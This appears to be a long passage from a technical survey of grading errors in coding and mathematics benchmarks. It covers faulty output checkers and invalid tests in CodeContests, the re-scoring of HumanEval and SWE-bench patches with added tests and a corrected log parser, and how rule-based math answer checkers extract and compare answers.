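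Checkers can have bugs too. Wang and colleagues had a language model write them and tested each one on the sample output from the problem statement. Shi and colleagues found a faulty checker for a problem that asks for a phone number split into hyphen-separated groups of two or three digits. The checker split the output at the hyphens and looked only at the groups, so it would accept `12-34-` for the number 1234, despite the extra hyphen at the end. To find such faults, they had a language model attack each checker with wrong outputs that looked right and valid outputs that looked unusual, and they repaired the checker whenever an attack worked. Fewer than 5% of cases needed a human expert.

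Many studies of test quality leave out problems with several valid answers because these problems are hard to grade offline. The error rates in these studies therefore do not measure errors caused by faulty checkers.

### Tests that break the problem's own rules

A problem statement sets constraints on the input, such as that a number is positive or that a graph has no cycles, and programmers rely on them. If a test violates a constraint, a correct program may crash, run forever or print nonsense. *Large Language Monkeys* gives the example of a test with a zero where the statement specifies a positive integer. A correct program that divides by that integer crashes and gets a Runtime Error verdict.

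CodeContests contains many such tests because DeepMind made them by randomly altering existing inputs, for instance by raising or lowering integers or swapping characters (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). The team kept a new input if 30 correct programs all gave the same output. But correct programs can agree on an illegal input, especially if they use the same algorithm, and another correct program may respond differently.

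An *input validator* is a program that checks whether a test meets every constraint in the problem statement. When Wang and colleagues ran validators on the 1.18 million tests in CodeContests, only 67.1% passed. Problems have 101 tests on average, so about 33 tests per problem are invalid. A program must pass every test, so small risks add up. If each invalid test had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a correct program, the 33 together would reject it 28% of the time.

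People make this mistake too. Codeforces lets competitors "hack" an accepted program by submitting an input that breaks it. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) reports that 15.4% of hacking attempts used an invalid input, which the site refused to run. Another 31.4% produced a wrong answer and 9.1% a timeout, so many accepted programs contained bugs.

A faulty validator can cause errors in either direction. Shi and colleagues describe two from CodeContests+:

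- One problem allows memory blocks of size 2ᵇ, with b from 0 to 29, but the validator demanded that b be at least 1. It therefore threw out every test with a block of size 1, and a program that mishandled such blocks could pass.
- Another problem allows at most 100,000 pairs of friends among 2,000 people, but the validator allowed every possible pair, almost 2 million. A correct program built for the stated limit could run out of time.

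*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) requires a formal proof that the test generator can produce only valid inputs, instead of relying on a validator. The proof shows only that the inputs meet the written constraints, which may themselves be wrong.

### Measuring error rates on old submissions

To measure a test suite, researchers take programs that the contest site accepted and programs that it rejected, and run them all on the new tests. The share of accepted programs that fail is an estimate of b, and the share of rejected programs that pass is an estimate of a. (Most of these papers report the complements: the *true positive rate* is 1 − b, and the *true negative rate* is 1 − a.)

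Li and colleagues had used a different method in 2022. They picked 50 problems that one of their models had solved and read one accepted program for each. With the original CodeContests tests, 62% of these programs were wrong. After they added the altered tests and dropped problems with too few tests, the share fell to 4%. On two older benchmarks, APPS and HumanEval, it was 60% and 30%. When they also counted programs that were correct but too slow, the CodeContests share fell only from 88% to 46%.

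Li and colleagues call these figures false-positive rates, but they are shares of *accepted* programs, whereas a is a share of *wrong* ones. The model had made up to a million attempts at each problem, so even fairly strict tests had many chances to accept a wrong one. The sample was also small. A result of 4% means two programs out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. Above all, reading accepted programs could not show how many correct ones the new tests rejected.

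Rejecting correct programs turned out to be the larger problem. Wang and colleagues took 10,166 problems from CodeContests, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions each, or 1.72 million programs in total. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. They also rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones, but only because they rejected nearly everything. Even a very good model would hardly ever be marked as solving these problems.

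Wang and colleagues replaced the tests with new ones. For each problem, one language model wrote a program that generates inputs, including large ones and special cases. A second model wrote a validator, and the first model revised its generator until every input passed. With 98 new tests per problem, a and b were both at most 10% on almost twice as many problems as with the 101 original tests. With only 25 new tests per problem, the number of such problems was still over 80% higher than with the original tests.

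More tests do not always help, because an extra test can only turn acceptances into rejections. It lowers a if it catches wrong programs, but raises b if it is faulty and rejects correct ones. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger versions of CodeContests+ rejected up to 89.35% of wrong programs but no longer accepted a high share of correct ones.

### Two measurements of the same tests

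Two later studies compared CodeContests+ with other test suites. One, *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), used 7,538 problems, each with 13 correct and 13 incorrect human submissions. In its own system, a language model writes three validators for each problem. The system tries them on 40 inputs, most of which are almost valid but break a rule, and keeps the best validator. It chooses output checkers in a similar way. Its tests include every small input where feasible, random and extreme inputs, and inputs designed to make inefficient programs run out of time.

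CodeHacker, a system by Shi and colleagues, instead writes tests against particular programs. It reads a wrong program that the existing tests accept, experiments with it and looks for a valid input that makes the program fail. Shi and colleagues reported results separately for 1,000 ordinary problems and 1,000 that need an output checker.

| Test suite | Zhou and colleagues: a | b | Shi and colleagues, ordinary problems: a | b | Shi and colleagues, checker problems: a | b |
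|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% | 22.3% | 15.3% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 16.3% | 3.5% | 14.5% | 17.3% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 1.7% | 24.6% | 13.4% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 14.3% | 4.0% | 16.0% | 3.4% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | – | – | – | – |
| CodeHacker | – | – | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 3.6% |

The two studies report very different results for the same suites. For CodeContests, b is 46.3% in one and 1.0% on ordinary problems in the other. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in preparation. Shi and colleagues first removed every test that failed their repaired validators, including 29% of those in CodeContests. They also used repaired checkers, tested only C++ programs and copied the official compilers. Removing invalid tests lowers b and can raise a, because an invalid test sometimes rejects a wrong program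 by accident. The two studies also used different problems, so we can't tell from the table how much each factor contributed.

The disagreement affects whether the tests appear to understate or overstate a model's ability. A model with a true score of 50% would have an observed score of 38.5% with Zhou and colleagues' rates for CodeContests+, and 55.2% with Shi and colleagues' rates for ordinary problems.

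The low values of a for CodeHacker should be treated with some caution because its tests target wrong programs that earlier tests had accepted. If the sample used for scoring included those same programs, a would probably be higher on new programs.

*AetherCode* shows this difficulty most clearly. It contains 456 problems and more than 30,000 human solutions, with at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect ones per problem. Its tests accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one, so both a and b are zero on the collection. But 67 expert programmers wrote tests specifically to break the incorrect solutions that the automatic tests had missed, so the perfect result is not an independent check on the tests. Even if nobody had seen the solutions beforehand, rejecting all 20 of 20 wrong programs would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 14%. *AetherCode* partly acknowledges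 this, and a second team of experienced problem setters reviewed the tests for every problem.

### When the official verdict is wrong

All these measurements rely on the contest site's verdict being correct. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, checked that assumption on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. They gave coding agents a problem statement and one accepted solution, and asked for tests that would expose bugs. They counted a failure only if a validator accepted the input and other accepted programs agreed on the right output.

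One agent proved that 589 of 20,375 accepted programs (2.9%) were wrong. Five agents together found 906 (4.4%). These are minimum figures, since the agents may have missed some bugs. The sample covers only the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each of 106 problems, so it does not give a rate for the whole site.

The checks removed many false alarms. The first agent's tests had produced 729 repeatable failures, judged against eight reference solutions. In 125 cases, a larger sample of accepted programs agreed with the supposedly wrong program, and Xie and colleagues withdrew the finding. Almost all 125 came from one problem on which the eight references were outliers. Another 15 failures were harmless rounding differences. Across the five agents, validators excluded another 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs.

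*Beyond the Verdict* gives two examples from the USA Computing Olympiad of faulty programs that received full marks. One contained a nested loop that ran 40 billion times on a valid input and exceeded the time limit. The other used a number as a special marker, but that number could also occur as a real value, and the program gave a wrong answer when it did.

Wrong labels distort the measured rates. If 2.9% of the programs labeled correct are really wrong, a perfect test suite would reject them and appear to have a b of 2.9%. Shi and colleagues make this argument about their own tests, attributing rejections of accepted programs to hidden bugs. Such bugs may explain part of their b of about 4%, but they do not show that bugs explain most of it. On checker problems, the new tests raised b only from 3.4% to 3.6%, so existing tests caused nearly all the rejections.

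The labels can also stop a test suite from improving. Xie and colleagues point out that CodeContests-O treats the official verdict as final, so when an accepted program fails a new test, its system repairs the test. If the program did have a bug, the system discards a result that correctly exposed it.

### Human bugs, model bugs and different machines

Most of the labelled programs come from people, and language models may make different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues also tested their system on 720 recent Codeforces problems, each with 33 programs written by models. On these programs, a was 1.3% and b was 1.2%, compared with 3.7% and 14.1% on human submissions. This does not prove that model-written programs are easier to grade, because the problems also differed and a newer model wrote the tests.

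Xie and colleagues' results on model-written programs are less reassuring. They collected 1,964 attempts by several models at 41 Codeforces problems from 2026. Of the 596 that passed the public sample tests, 63 failed at least one of the test suites being compared and so were known to be wrong. With 50 tests per problem, the method behind CodeContests+ caught 80.9% of the 63, while a coding agent's tests caught 95.2%. The true shares may be lower, because the 63 exclude any wrong program that every suite missed. On the other hand, the comparison also left out programs that failed the public samples, which are usually the easiest to reject.

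A verdict also depends on the machine that runs the program. When Xie and colleagues reran AtCoder's official tests on their own system, the tests rejected only 93.6% of a set of programs that the site had rejected. Most of the rest had exceeded the time limit, which the study did not count as a logic bug. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* that slow but correct programs behaved inconsistently on different judges, so they used only fast, correct programs to check whether new tests were valid.

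### How many tests are enough?

Luo and colleagues also offer a mathematical answer to the question in their title. They record the results of wrong programs in a table with a row for each program and a column for each test, writing 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Their example has four programs:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
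| Program C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2. Since 0 + 0 = 0, any program in the table that passes tests 1 and 2 also passes test 3, so test 3 adds nothing. The other three columns are independent, which means none can be built from the others. The number of independent columns is the *rank* of the table, here 3.

The same reasoning works for a table of any size. If the rank is R, one can choose R independent columns and write every other column as a weighted sum of them. A program with zeros in all the chosen columns then has zeros everywhere. So the R chosen tests reject every program in the table that the full suite rejects, and distinguish all the patterns of failure. The rank was below 20 on most of the problems Luo and colleagues examined, and close to 30 on some.

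The rank is an upper limit, and fewer tests may be enough to reject all the programs. In the example, tests 3 and 4 are enough. But the argument applies only to programs already in the table. If program E failed test 3 and passed the rest, tests 1, 2 and 4 would accept it, and adding its row would raise the rank to 4. Choosing which tests to keep also requires the full suite and its results. Luo and colleagues assume that the official tests cover every possible error, which the AtCoder audit contradicts. Their result is therefore good for shortening an existing suite, but it cannot guarantee that the suite will catch the next model's mistakes.

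The rank, R, also equals the number of independent rows, so Luo and colleagues used it to decide how many wrong programs to keep as well. For each problem, they removed programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, then picked R of the rest whose failures overlapped as little as possible. This gave 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the submissions they started with. Tests from the best combination of language model and test-writing method rejected only 63% of these programs.

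In a comparison on 100 problems, one method rejected nearly 100% of all the collected wrong programs, but only a little over 50% of the selected ones. Most wrong contest submissions contain common bugs that almost any test will catch, and these submissions dominate the average over the full collection. A test suite's false-positive rate therefore depends heavily on which wrong programs researchers try it on. If a strong model avoids the common bugs and makes mainly subtle errors, its wrong programs will pass more often than a rate measured on ordinary human submissions suggests.

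## Adding tests and scoring the same outputs again

Contest sites keep a verdict for every old submission, but no such record exists for a model's answer to a HumanEval task or a GitHub issue. Researchers who suspect that the tests are too weak can still check them more simply, by writing more tests and grading the model's existing outputs again. Since the outputs are the same, any change in the score must come from the grader.

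As with contest problems, extra tests can only turn acceptances into rejections. If they change the false-positive rate from a to a′ and the false-negative rate from b to b′, the score falls by

(1 − p)(a − a′) + p(b′ − b)

The first term is the share of all outputs that are wrong and that only the new tests catch. The second is the share that are correct but that the new tests reject by mistake. Re-scoring measures only their sum. If the true score is 60%, a fall of 6 points could mean that the false positive rate a dropped by 15 points, that the false negative rate b rose by 10 points, or some mixture. Studies of this kind usually attribute most or all of the fall to false positives under the original tests, which is right only if the added tests are correct.

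Re-scoring with added tests mostly exposes false positives. It doesn't detect correct outputs that the old tests wrongly failed, because those outputs still fail after more tests are added.

### HumanEval and contest problems

In an early example, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) added tests to HumanEval in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, using EvalPlus, a system they built to add tests to existing benchmarks. Each test needs an input and an expected output. ChatGPT is given the reference program and a few existing tests, and writes about 30 difficult inputs per task. A conventional program then makes about 1,000 more by altering these, for example by adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list or deleting part of a string. EvalPlus runs the reference program on each input to get the expected output. A model's program fails if it returns something else.

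Altered inputs can break the rules of a task, so Liu and colleagues wrote preconditions for 83 of the 164 tasks (for example, that a number must be positive) and threw out inputs that violated them. The average number of tests per task rose about 80-fold, from 9.6 to 764.1.

In one task, a program must return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a Python set, which does not preserve order. Small numbers often come out of a set in order anyway, and the program passed all the original tests. But given two copies of the list 6, 8, 1, it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

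Liu and colleagues re-scored 26 models, and almost every result fell, by up to 19.3% of its original value at pass@1 and 28.9% at pass@100. GPT-4, for example, fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, a drop of 12.2 points or about 14% of its score. The effect of repeated attempts depended on the model. StableLM, the weakest, fell only from 2.7% to 2.6% at pass@1 but from 15.8% to 11.9% at pass@100. ChatGPT lost 6.9 points at pass@1 and only 2.9 at pass@100. With many attempts, false positives matter most on tasks that a model cannot solve, and a weak model has more such tasks.

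The extra tests changed the ranking of some models. On the original tests, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ChatGPT tied at 73.2%, ahead of Phind-CodeLlama at 71.3%. With the extra tests, Phind scored 67.1%, WizardCoder 64.6% and ChatGPT 63.4%. On 164 tasks, WizardCoder's lead over ChatGPT is two tasks and Phind's is six, so the new ranking is not much more certain than the old one.

The reference programs were also faulty on 18 tasks, or 11% of the benchmark. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. One program for checking whether a date is valid contained the condition `month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`, which Python parses as "(one of these months and a day below 1) or any day above 30". The program therefore rejected 31 December. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference programs before using them. Otherwise, their generator would have produced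 tests that reject correct programs.

Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. A selection averaging 16.1 per task lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, close to the 76.2% from the full set. The most useful tests were those that had caught wrong programs by other models, and selecting tests by that criterion alone gave 78.7%. Selecting tests to run every branch of the reference program that the full set ran gave 86.0%, barely below the original score. Tests selected this way can run a line of code without checking anything that a model is likely to get wrong.

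Adding tests also lowers scores when the tests come from contest organisers instead of a generator. For *OJBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 232 problems from China's national informatics olympiad and the university contest ICPC, with an average of 32 official tests each. They graded models on more and more of the tests, and every model's score fell, including strong reasoning models of the time such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Problems stayed in the set only if contestants' correct submissions passed the tests, so most of the fall probably comes from wrong programs, not from bad tests.

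### SWE-bench: new tests and a corrected log parser

Adding a test to a repository task is harder, because the test has to fit into a large project and import the right parts of it. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to add tests to SWE-bench Verified and to SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes. The model reads the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project. It then narrows down likely places for a new test, from files to functions or classes to lines, and writes the tests. It makes 61 attempts per task, which cost about $1.60 in total.

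The new tests run once on the project with the reference patch and once with an agent's patch that passed the original tests. If the results differ, one of the patches or the new test is wrong. Two of the researchers examined each such case and decided whether the original tests were inadequate.

In one task from the plotting library seaborn, a function that fits a curve to data must handle missing values. The original test had missing values in both `x` and `y`. An IBM agent's patch removed them from each list separately, then raised an error if the lists had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one in which only `x` had a missing value.

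Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the harness. SWE-bench uses a hand-written parser for each project to read test results from a log. In Django's logs, some tests take up two lines: the test's name, then a description followed by "ok". The parser read only the second line, so it recorded one test's name as "Regression for #9362". The corrected parser searches back through earlier lines until it finds text formatted like a test name. The correction changed the stored test lists for more than half the tasks in both subsets. The errors matter because a test missing from the list can fail without affecting the verdict.

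| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 | 26 |
| Tasks with corrected test lists | 164 | 271 |
| Wrongly passed patches found by new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrongly passed patches found by the corrected parser | 64 | 79 |
| Total, counting each patch once | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard entries that changed rank | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 11 of 45 (24.4%) |

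On Lite, the new tests also caught 58 of the 64 patches that the corrected parser rejected. On Verified, they caught only two of the patches that the parser rejected, so better tests alone would have missed 77 of the 169 wrongly passed patches. Parser errors can presumably also make correct patches fail, since the harness counts a missing test as a failure. Yu and colleagues re-scored only patches that had passed, so they could not have found such cases.

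Before the correction, Amazon's Q Developer Agent led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%. Many ranks changed even though the correction was small. An average entry on Verified lost fewer than four patches, or about 0.8 points, but many neighbours on the leaderboard were less than a point apart. Two of the entries that swapped places on Lite had started with identical scores.

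UTBoost can write new tests only for tasks that at least one agent has passed, because it needs a patch to compare with the reference. That covered 224 of the 300 tasks on Lite. The tests for the other 76 were unchanged, and a later model might pass them with a wrong patch.

### Comparing accepted patches with the reference patch

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran the remaining developer tests on the 877 accepted patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed, and the agents' scores dropped by 4.5 points on average. In one case, an agent changed Django's encoding of session data to a format the existing decoder could not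 read. The decoder's test was in a file that SWE-bench did not run.

This is strong evidence of false positives because the projects' own developers wrote the tests, and the researchers excluded flaky tests and failures that were only about code style.

They then looked for errors that even the full set of developer tests would miss. Their tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that lead to the changed code and that developers already test directly. It gives GPT-4o mini both patches and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. To count, a test had to pass in all 20 runs with one patch and fail at least once with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

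A difference in behaviour is not yet a bug, as the manual review showed. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently, and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Some examples show how the cases differ:

- **Wrong.** The algebra library SymPy crashed when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off, complaining of imaginary coordinates. An agent's patch stopped the crash by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off. Points that really do have imaginary coordinates then got through as well.
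- **Uncertain.** The plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file. An agent's patch drops the figure's link to its drawing canvas when saving, and leaves it empty after loading. With the reference patch, the canvas is still accessible after loading. The issue does not say which is right.
- **Correct.** Two patches differed from the reference only on inputs that the program was never meant to handle.

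Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of accepted patches are wrong, extrapolating from the 22 and adding the patches that only the developer tests had caught. This would inflate scores by 6.4 points on average (6.2 in their abstract). The estimate counts all 51 uncertain patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Most of that range comes from vague issues, and more testing would not narrow it until someone decided what the software should do. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) audits such evidence and likewise concludes that a difference from the reference patch still has to be judged against the issue's requirements.

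### How much the score falls depends on the added tests

Two newer studies found larger drops in SWE-bench Verified scores than UTBoost had. *Probe to Generate* (2026) re-scored ten leading agents, and each lost between 21 and 45 accepted patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project by UTBoost's lead researcher, re-scored 11,041 accepted patches from 30 agents and rejected 2,184 of them. The top agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

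| Tests added to SWE-bench Verified | Agents | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, with corrected parser | 45 | about 0.8 points |
| All developer tests (Wang and colleagues) | 3 | 4.5 points |
| *Probe to Generate* | 10 | 6.6 points |
| *SWE-ABS* | 30 | 14.6 points |

Differences between the agents do not explain the spread. The UTBoost tests lowered the scores of the ten agents in *Probe to Generate* by only 2.4 points. They lowered the score of the top agent in SWE-ABS by 1.0 point, while the newer tests lowered it by 16.6 points.

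SWE-ABS searches more aggressively for weak spots in the tests. It traces which lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them, and has a language model write tests that run those lines. Then it has a model write deliberately wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds tests to reject them. This strengthened the tests on 50.2% of the tasks. The rate was similar on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, so harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests.

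More thorough tests can also reject more correct patches. This may have happened in an example that Yu and colleagues use to show a weak test. The issue was a request to change how Django's PostgreSQL client passes on a password. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches do not, and they fail a new test with a numeric password. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong because the function that receives the password accepts only text. But the request, as they summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords. Unless Django officially supports them, the test is checking a detail of the reference patch, and a cautious reviewer might have called these patches uncertain.

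### When the added tests are wrong

The most careful check of added tests uses a much simpler benchmark, MBPP, which is a set of short Python tasks. EvalPlus also extends MBPP, from about three tests per task to 105. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled programs from a small Qwen model and found that 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The usual interpretation is that these programs are wrong, which would make nearly one in six of the original passes false.

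The study then trained the model with the original tests as the reward, and collected all 2,821 outputs that passed those tests but failed the extended ones. Instead of assuming that they were wrong, it classified every one under written rules, with a person ruling on the disputed tasks. Only 1,342, or 47.6%, contained a confirmed bug, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The figure had started at 69% and fell as the review turned up more faults in the extended tests. In two other model families, the shares were 45% and 63%. (The 15.3% and the 47.6% come from different sets of programs, before and during training. Gupta and Joshi quote them together, but multiplying them would not give a reliable false-positive rate.)

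The rejections without a confirmed bug had several causes:

- **A faulty reference program.** One task asks for the longest run of capital letters. The reference program overwrites its best result so far instead of keeping the larger one, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers. For "Aaa", the stored answer is 0 and the right one is 1.
- **Invalid inputs.** A task that is defined only for whole numbers had three tests with decimal inputs such as 1000000.0. Programs that relied on the stated rule crashed. All 97 rejected outputs for this task were the fault of the tests.
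- **An unstated requirement.** Another task says to remove names that start with a lowercase letter. The reference program also removes names with capitals after the first letter, and 38 of 111 tests reject programs that follow the instructions.
- **A case the task does not settle.** Is an empty string a balanced set of brackets? For 60 of the 81 rejected outputs on one task, this was the only test they failed.

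Some correct programs were also just too slow for the larger inputs.

A few bad test sets produced a large share of these faults, while most tasks had mostly sound rejections. The share of rejected outputs with confirmed bugs was 48% overall, but it averaged 81% when each task counted equally. This concentration makes the problem easier to fix, because reviewers can start with the tasks that have the most rejections. It also means that a re-scored benchmark may contain some tasks that a correct program can no longer pass.

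MBPP tasks are short and the models were small, so the figure of one half does not apply to SWE-bench. UTBoost also reviewed the disagreements by hand, which should have removed many of these errors. But lower scores alone do not show which kind of rejection caused them.

The minimum safeguard is to check that the reference patch still passes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference patch. But this safeguard would not have caught any of the faulty MBPP tests, because their expected answers came from the reference program. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which strengthens tests for training coding agents, also requires every new check to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour, not from how the reference patch happens to work.

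SWE-ABS also runs its tests on alternative patches. A language model writes variants of the reference patch, and three models vote on whether each variant behaves the same. If a variant judged equivalent fails a test, the system loosens that test. This directly addresses the second term of the formula, but only for variants close to the reference, and only if the vote is right.

Training results give some indirect evidence that strengthened tests can be better overall. *Arctic-SWE* trained agents on the same 4,889 tasks with either the original or the strengthened tests. The agent trained with the strengthened tests scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the other had reached at most 55.5 after 350. This would be hard to explain if the new tests mainly rejected correct patches. On MBPP, switching to the extended tests for training changed performance on new tasks by only 0.2 points, but the models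 were far smaller and the review found that many of the extra rejections were mistakes.

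## Rule-based answer checkers in mathematics

Each mathematics problem comes with one reference answer instead of a test suite. The checker has to determine whether the model's answer is the same number or expression, even if it is written differently. Rule-based checkers do this with text patterns and algebra software instead of a language model. They usually err by rejecting a correct answer because of how the model wrote it, and seldom accept a wrong one.

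### Finding the answer

A checker first has to find the final answer in a response that may be thousands of words long. Some checkers look for a box, written `\boxed{...}` in LaTeX, the typesetting language that models use for formulas. Others look for a set phrase such as "Answer:" or take the last number in the text. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) uses the last box in each response and counts the response as incorrect if extraction fails.

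All of these rules can go wrong. The last-number rule extracts 2 from 14 + 7√2. A box rule can fail on nested braces. A helper function from Hazy Research, a Stanford lab, reads a box only up to the first closing brace, so it extracts `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much the choice of rule matters by scoring the same outputs in three ways. The outputs were answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to the 1,319 school word problems in the GSM8K test set. Taking the last number as the answer gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after `####`, the marker used in GSM8K's own solutions, gave 87.87%, and a looser pattern that searched for phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. The last-number rule can credit a wrong response that ends on the right number by luck, but this is rare, so most of the 36-point gap between the highest and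 lowest scores probably consists of correct answers that the loose pattern missed.

### From text to a verdict

Suppose the model's output ends with `Answer: 0.5.` and the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`. A rule that takes everything after `Answer:` extracts `0.5.`, including the full stop.

The checker then cleans the text. It typically deletes spaces, dollar signs and units, and converts variants of a command to one standard form, for example by replacing `\dfrac` (a larger fraction) with `\frac`. Only some checkers also delete a final full stop.

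The checker then runs a series of comparisons, usually starting with the one that needs the least computation. It first compares the two strings. If they differ, it tries to parse both as numbers and allows a small tolerance, so that 0.333333 can match 1/3. If that also fails, it converts both into objects for a computer algebra system, usually the Python library SymPy, subtracts one from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero. The table shows how two versions of such a checker handle the example.

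| Stage | Full stop removed | Full stop kept |
|---|---|---|
| Text after cleaning | `0.5` | `0.5.` |
| Same string as `\frac{1}{2}`? | No | No |
| Can both be read as plain numbers? | No, `\frac{1}{2}` is still LaTeX | No |
| Algebra system | Reads 0.5 and 1/2, difference 0 | Cannot read `0.5.` |
| Verdict | Correct | Incorrect |

Cleaning can also make a checker accept wrong answers. One comparison function in use deletes all round brackets and braces before it compares strings, so it accepts 2(x+1) when the reference is 2x+1. It also accepts a number that is exactly 100 times too large or too small, in case one side is a percentage.

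Algebraic simplification can be slow or fail. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), which checks equations while a model is still writing them, instead uses a method from an algebra benchmark that replaces the variables with sampled values and compares the results. For example, (x − 1)² and x² − 2x + 1 both give 4 when x is 3. Agreement at a few points is good evidence but not a proof. The system distinguishes four outcomes: the equation holds, it fails, the software cannot evaluate it, or time runs out. Benchmarks that score answers only as right or wrong commonly count the last two outcomes as wrong.

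Checkers that translate answers into SymPy still reject some correct ones. In an example from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), SymPy did not match −4in with −4ni because the reference answer set the imaginary unit in upright type (`\mathrm{i}`) and the model's answer did not. In another, the two answers used different letters for a variable, and the reference began with the words "The generating function is".

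Checkers sometimes reject equivalent answers deliberately. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is 1 < x < 2, but by default rejects 1 < x < 2 when the reference is the interval. Otherwise, a model asked to solve an inequality could get credit for copying the question back as its answer.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) estimates how much each stage can lower a score. It used 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B, eight for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the model had learned in training to box its answers and often omitted that line.

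| Checker | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line only, string comparison | 18.55% | 5.00% |
| "Answer:" line or box, string comparison | 78.15% | 73.33% |
| Math-Verify | 96.35% | 75.83% |

When the checker also looked for a boxed answer, scores on MATH-500 rose by almost 60 points, and switching to Math-Verify added another 18. *Scorer Choice* attributes the 18 points to algebraic comparison, which can match √8 with 2√2. Math-Verify also extracts answers in its own way, so part of the gain may come from extraction. On AIME, an American contest, Math-Verify added only 2.5 points. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which can be written in few ways.

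### Rewriting correct answers

Testing a checker on model outputs is slow because someone has to decide which outputs are correct. Xin avoided this in a September 2026 audit by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as replacing `\frac{1}{2}` with `\dfrac{1}{2}`, so any rejection was a false negative. Other rewrites changed the value, for instance by adding 1, and accepting one of those was a false positive. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Synthetic answers made up 2,000 of the 4,990 because the existing datasets contained hardly any sets or intervals.

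The audit covered four configurations. Two used Math-Verify, one set to look for LaTeX and the other for plain expressions such as `1/2`. The third was a string cleaner from the DeepSeekMath project, and the fourth was a cascade that compares strings, then numbers, then SymPy expressions.

| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites scored | Accepted | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | about 42% |
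| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| String cleaner | 28,570 | 95.2% | about 87% |

The simplest program, the string cleaner, came first because Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is meant to handle. For the string cleaner, that excluded sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. The last column, calculated from Xin's detailed results, includes every form, and there the string cleaner and the cascade are tied.

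The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. About a quarter of the rewrites were in forms that the plain-expression setting is not meant to handle. Xin's figures give a disagreement rate of about 36% when these are excluded, which is still high enough that a paper needs to state its configuration, not just that it "used Math-Verify". Neither setting represents ordinary use, though. Xin calls the LaTeX setting the library's default, but Hugging Face says the default combines both settings and recommends the combination for reading model outputs.

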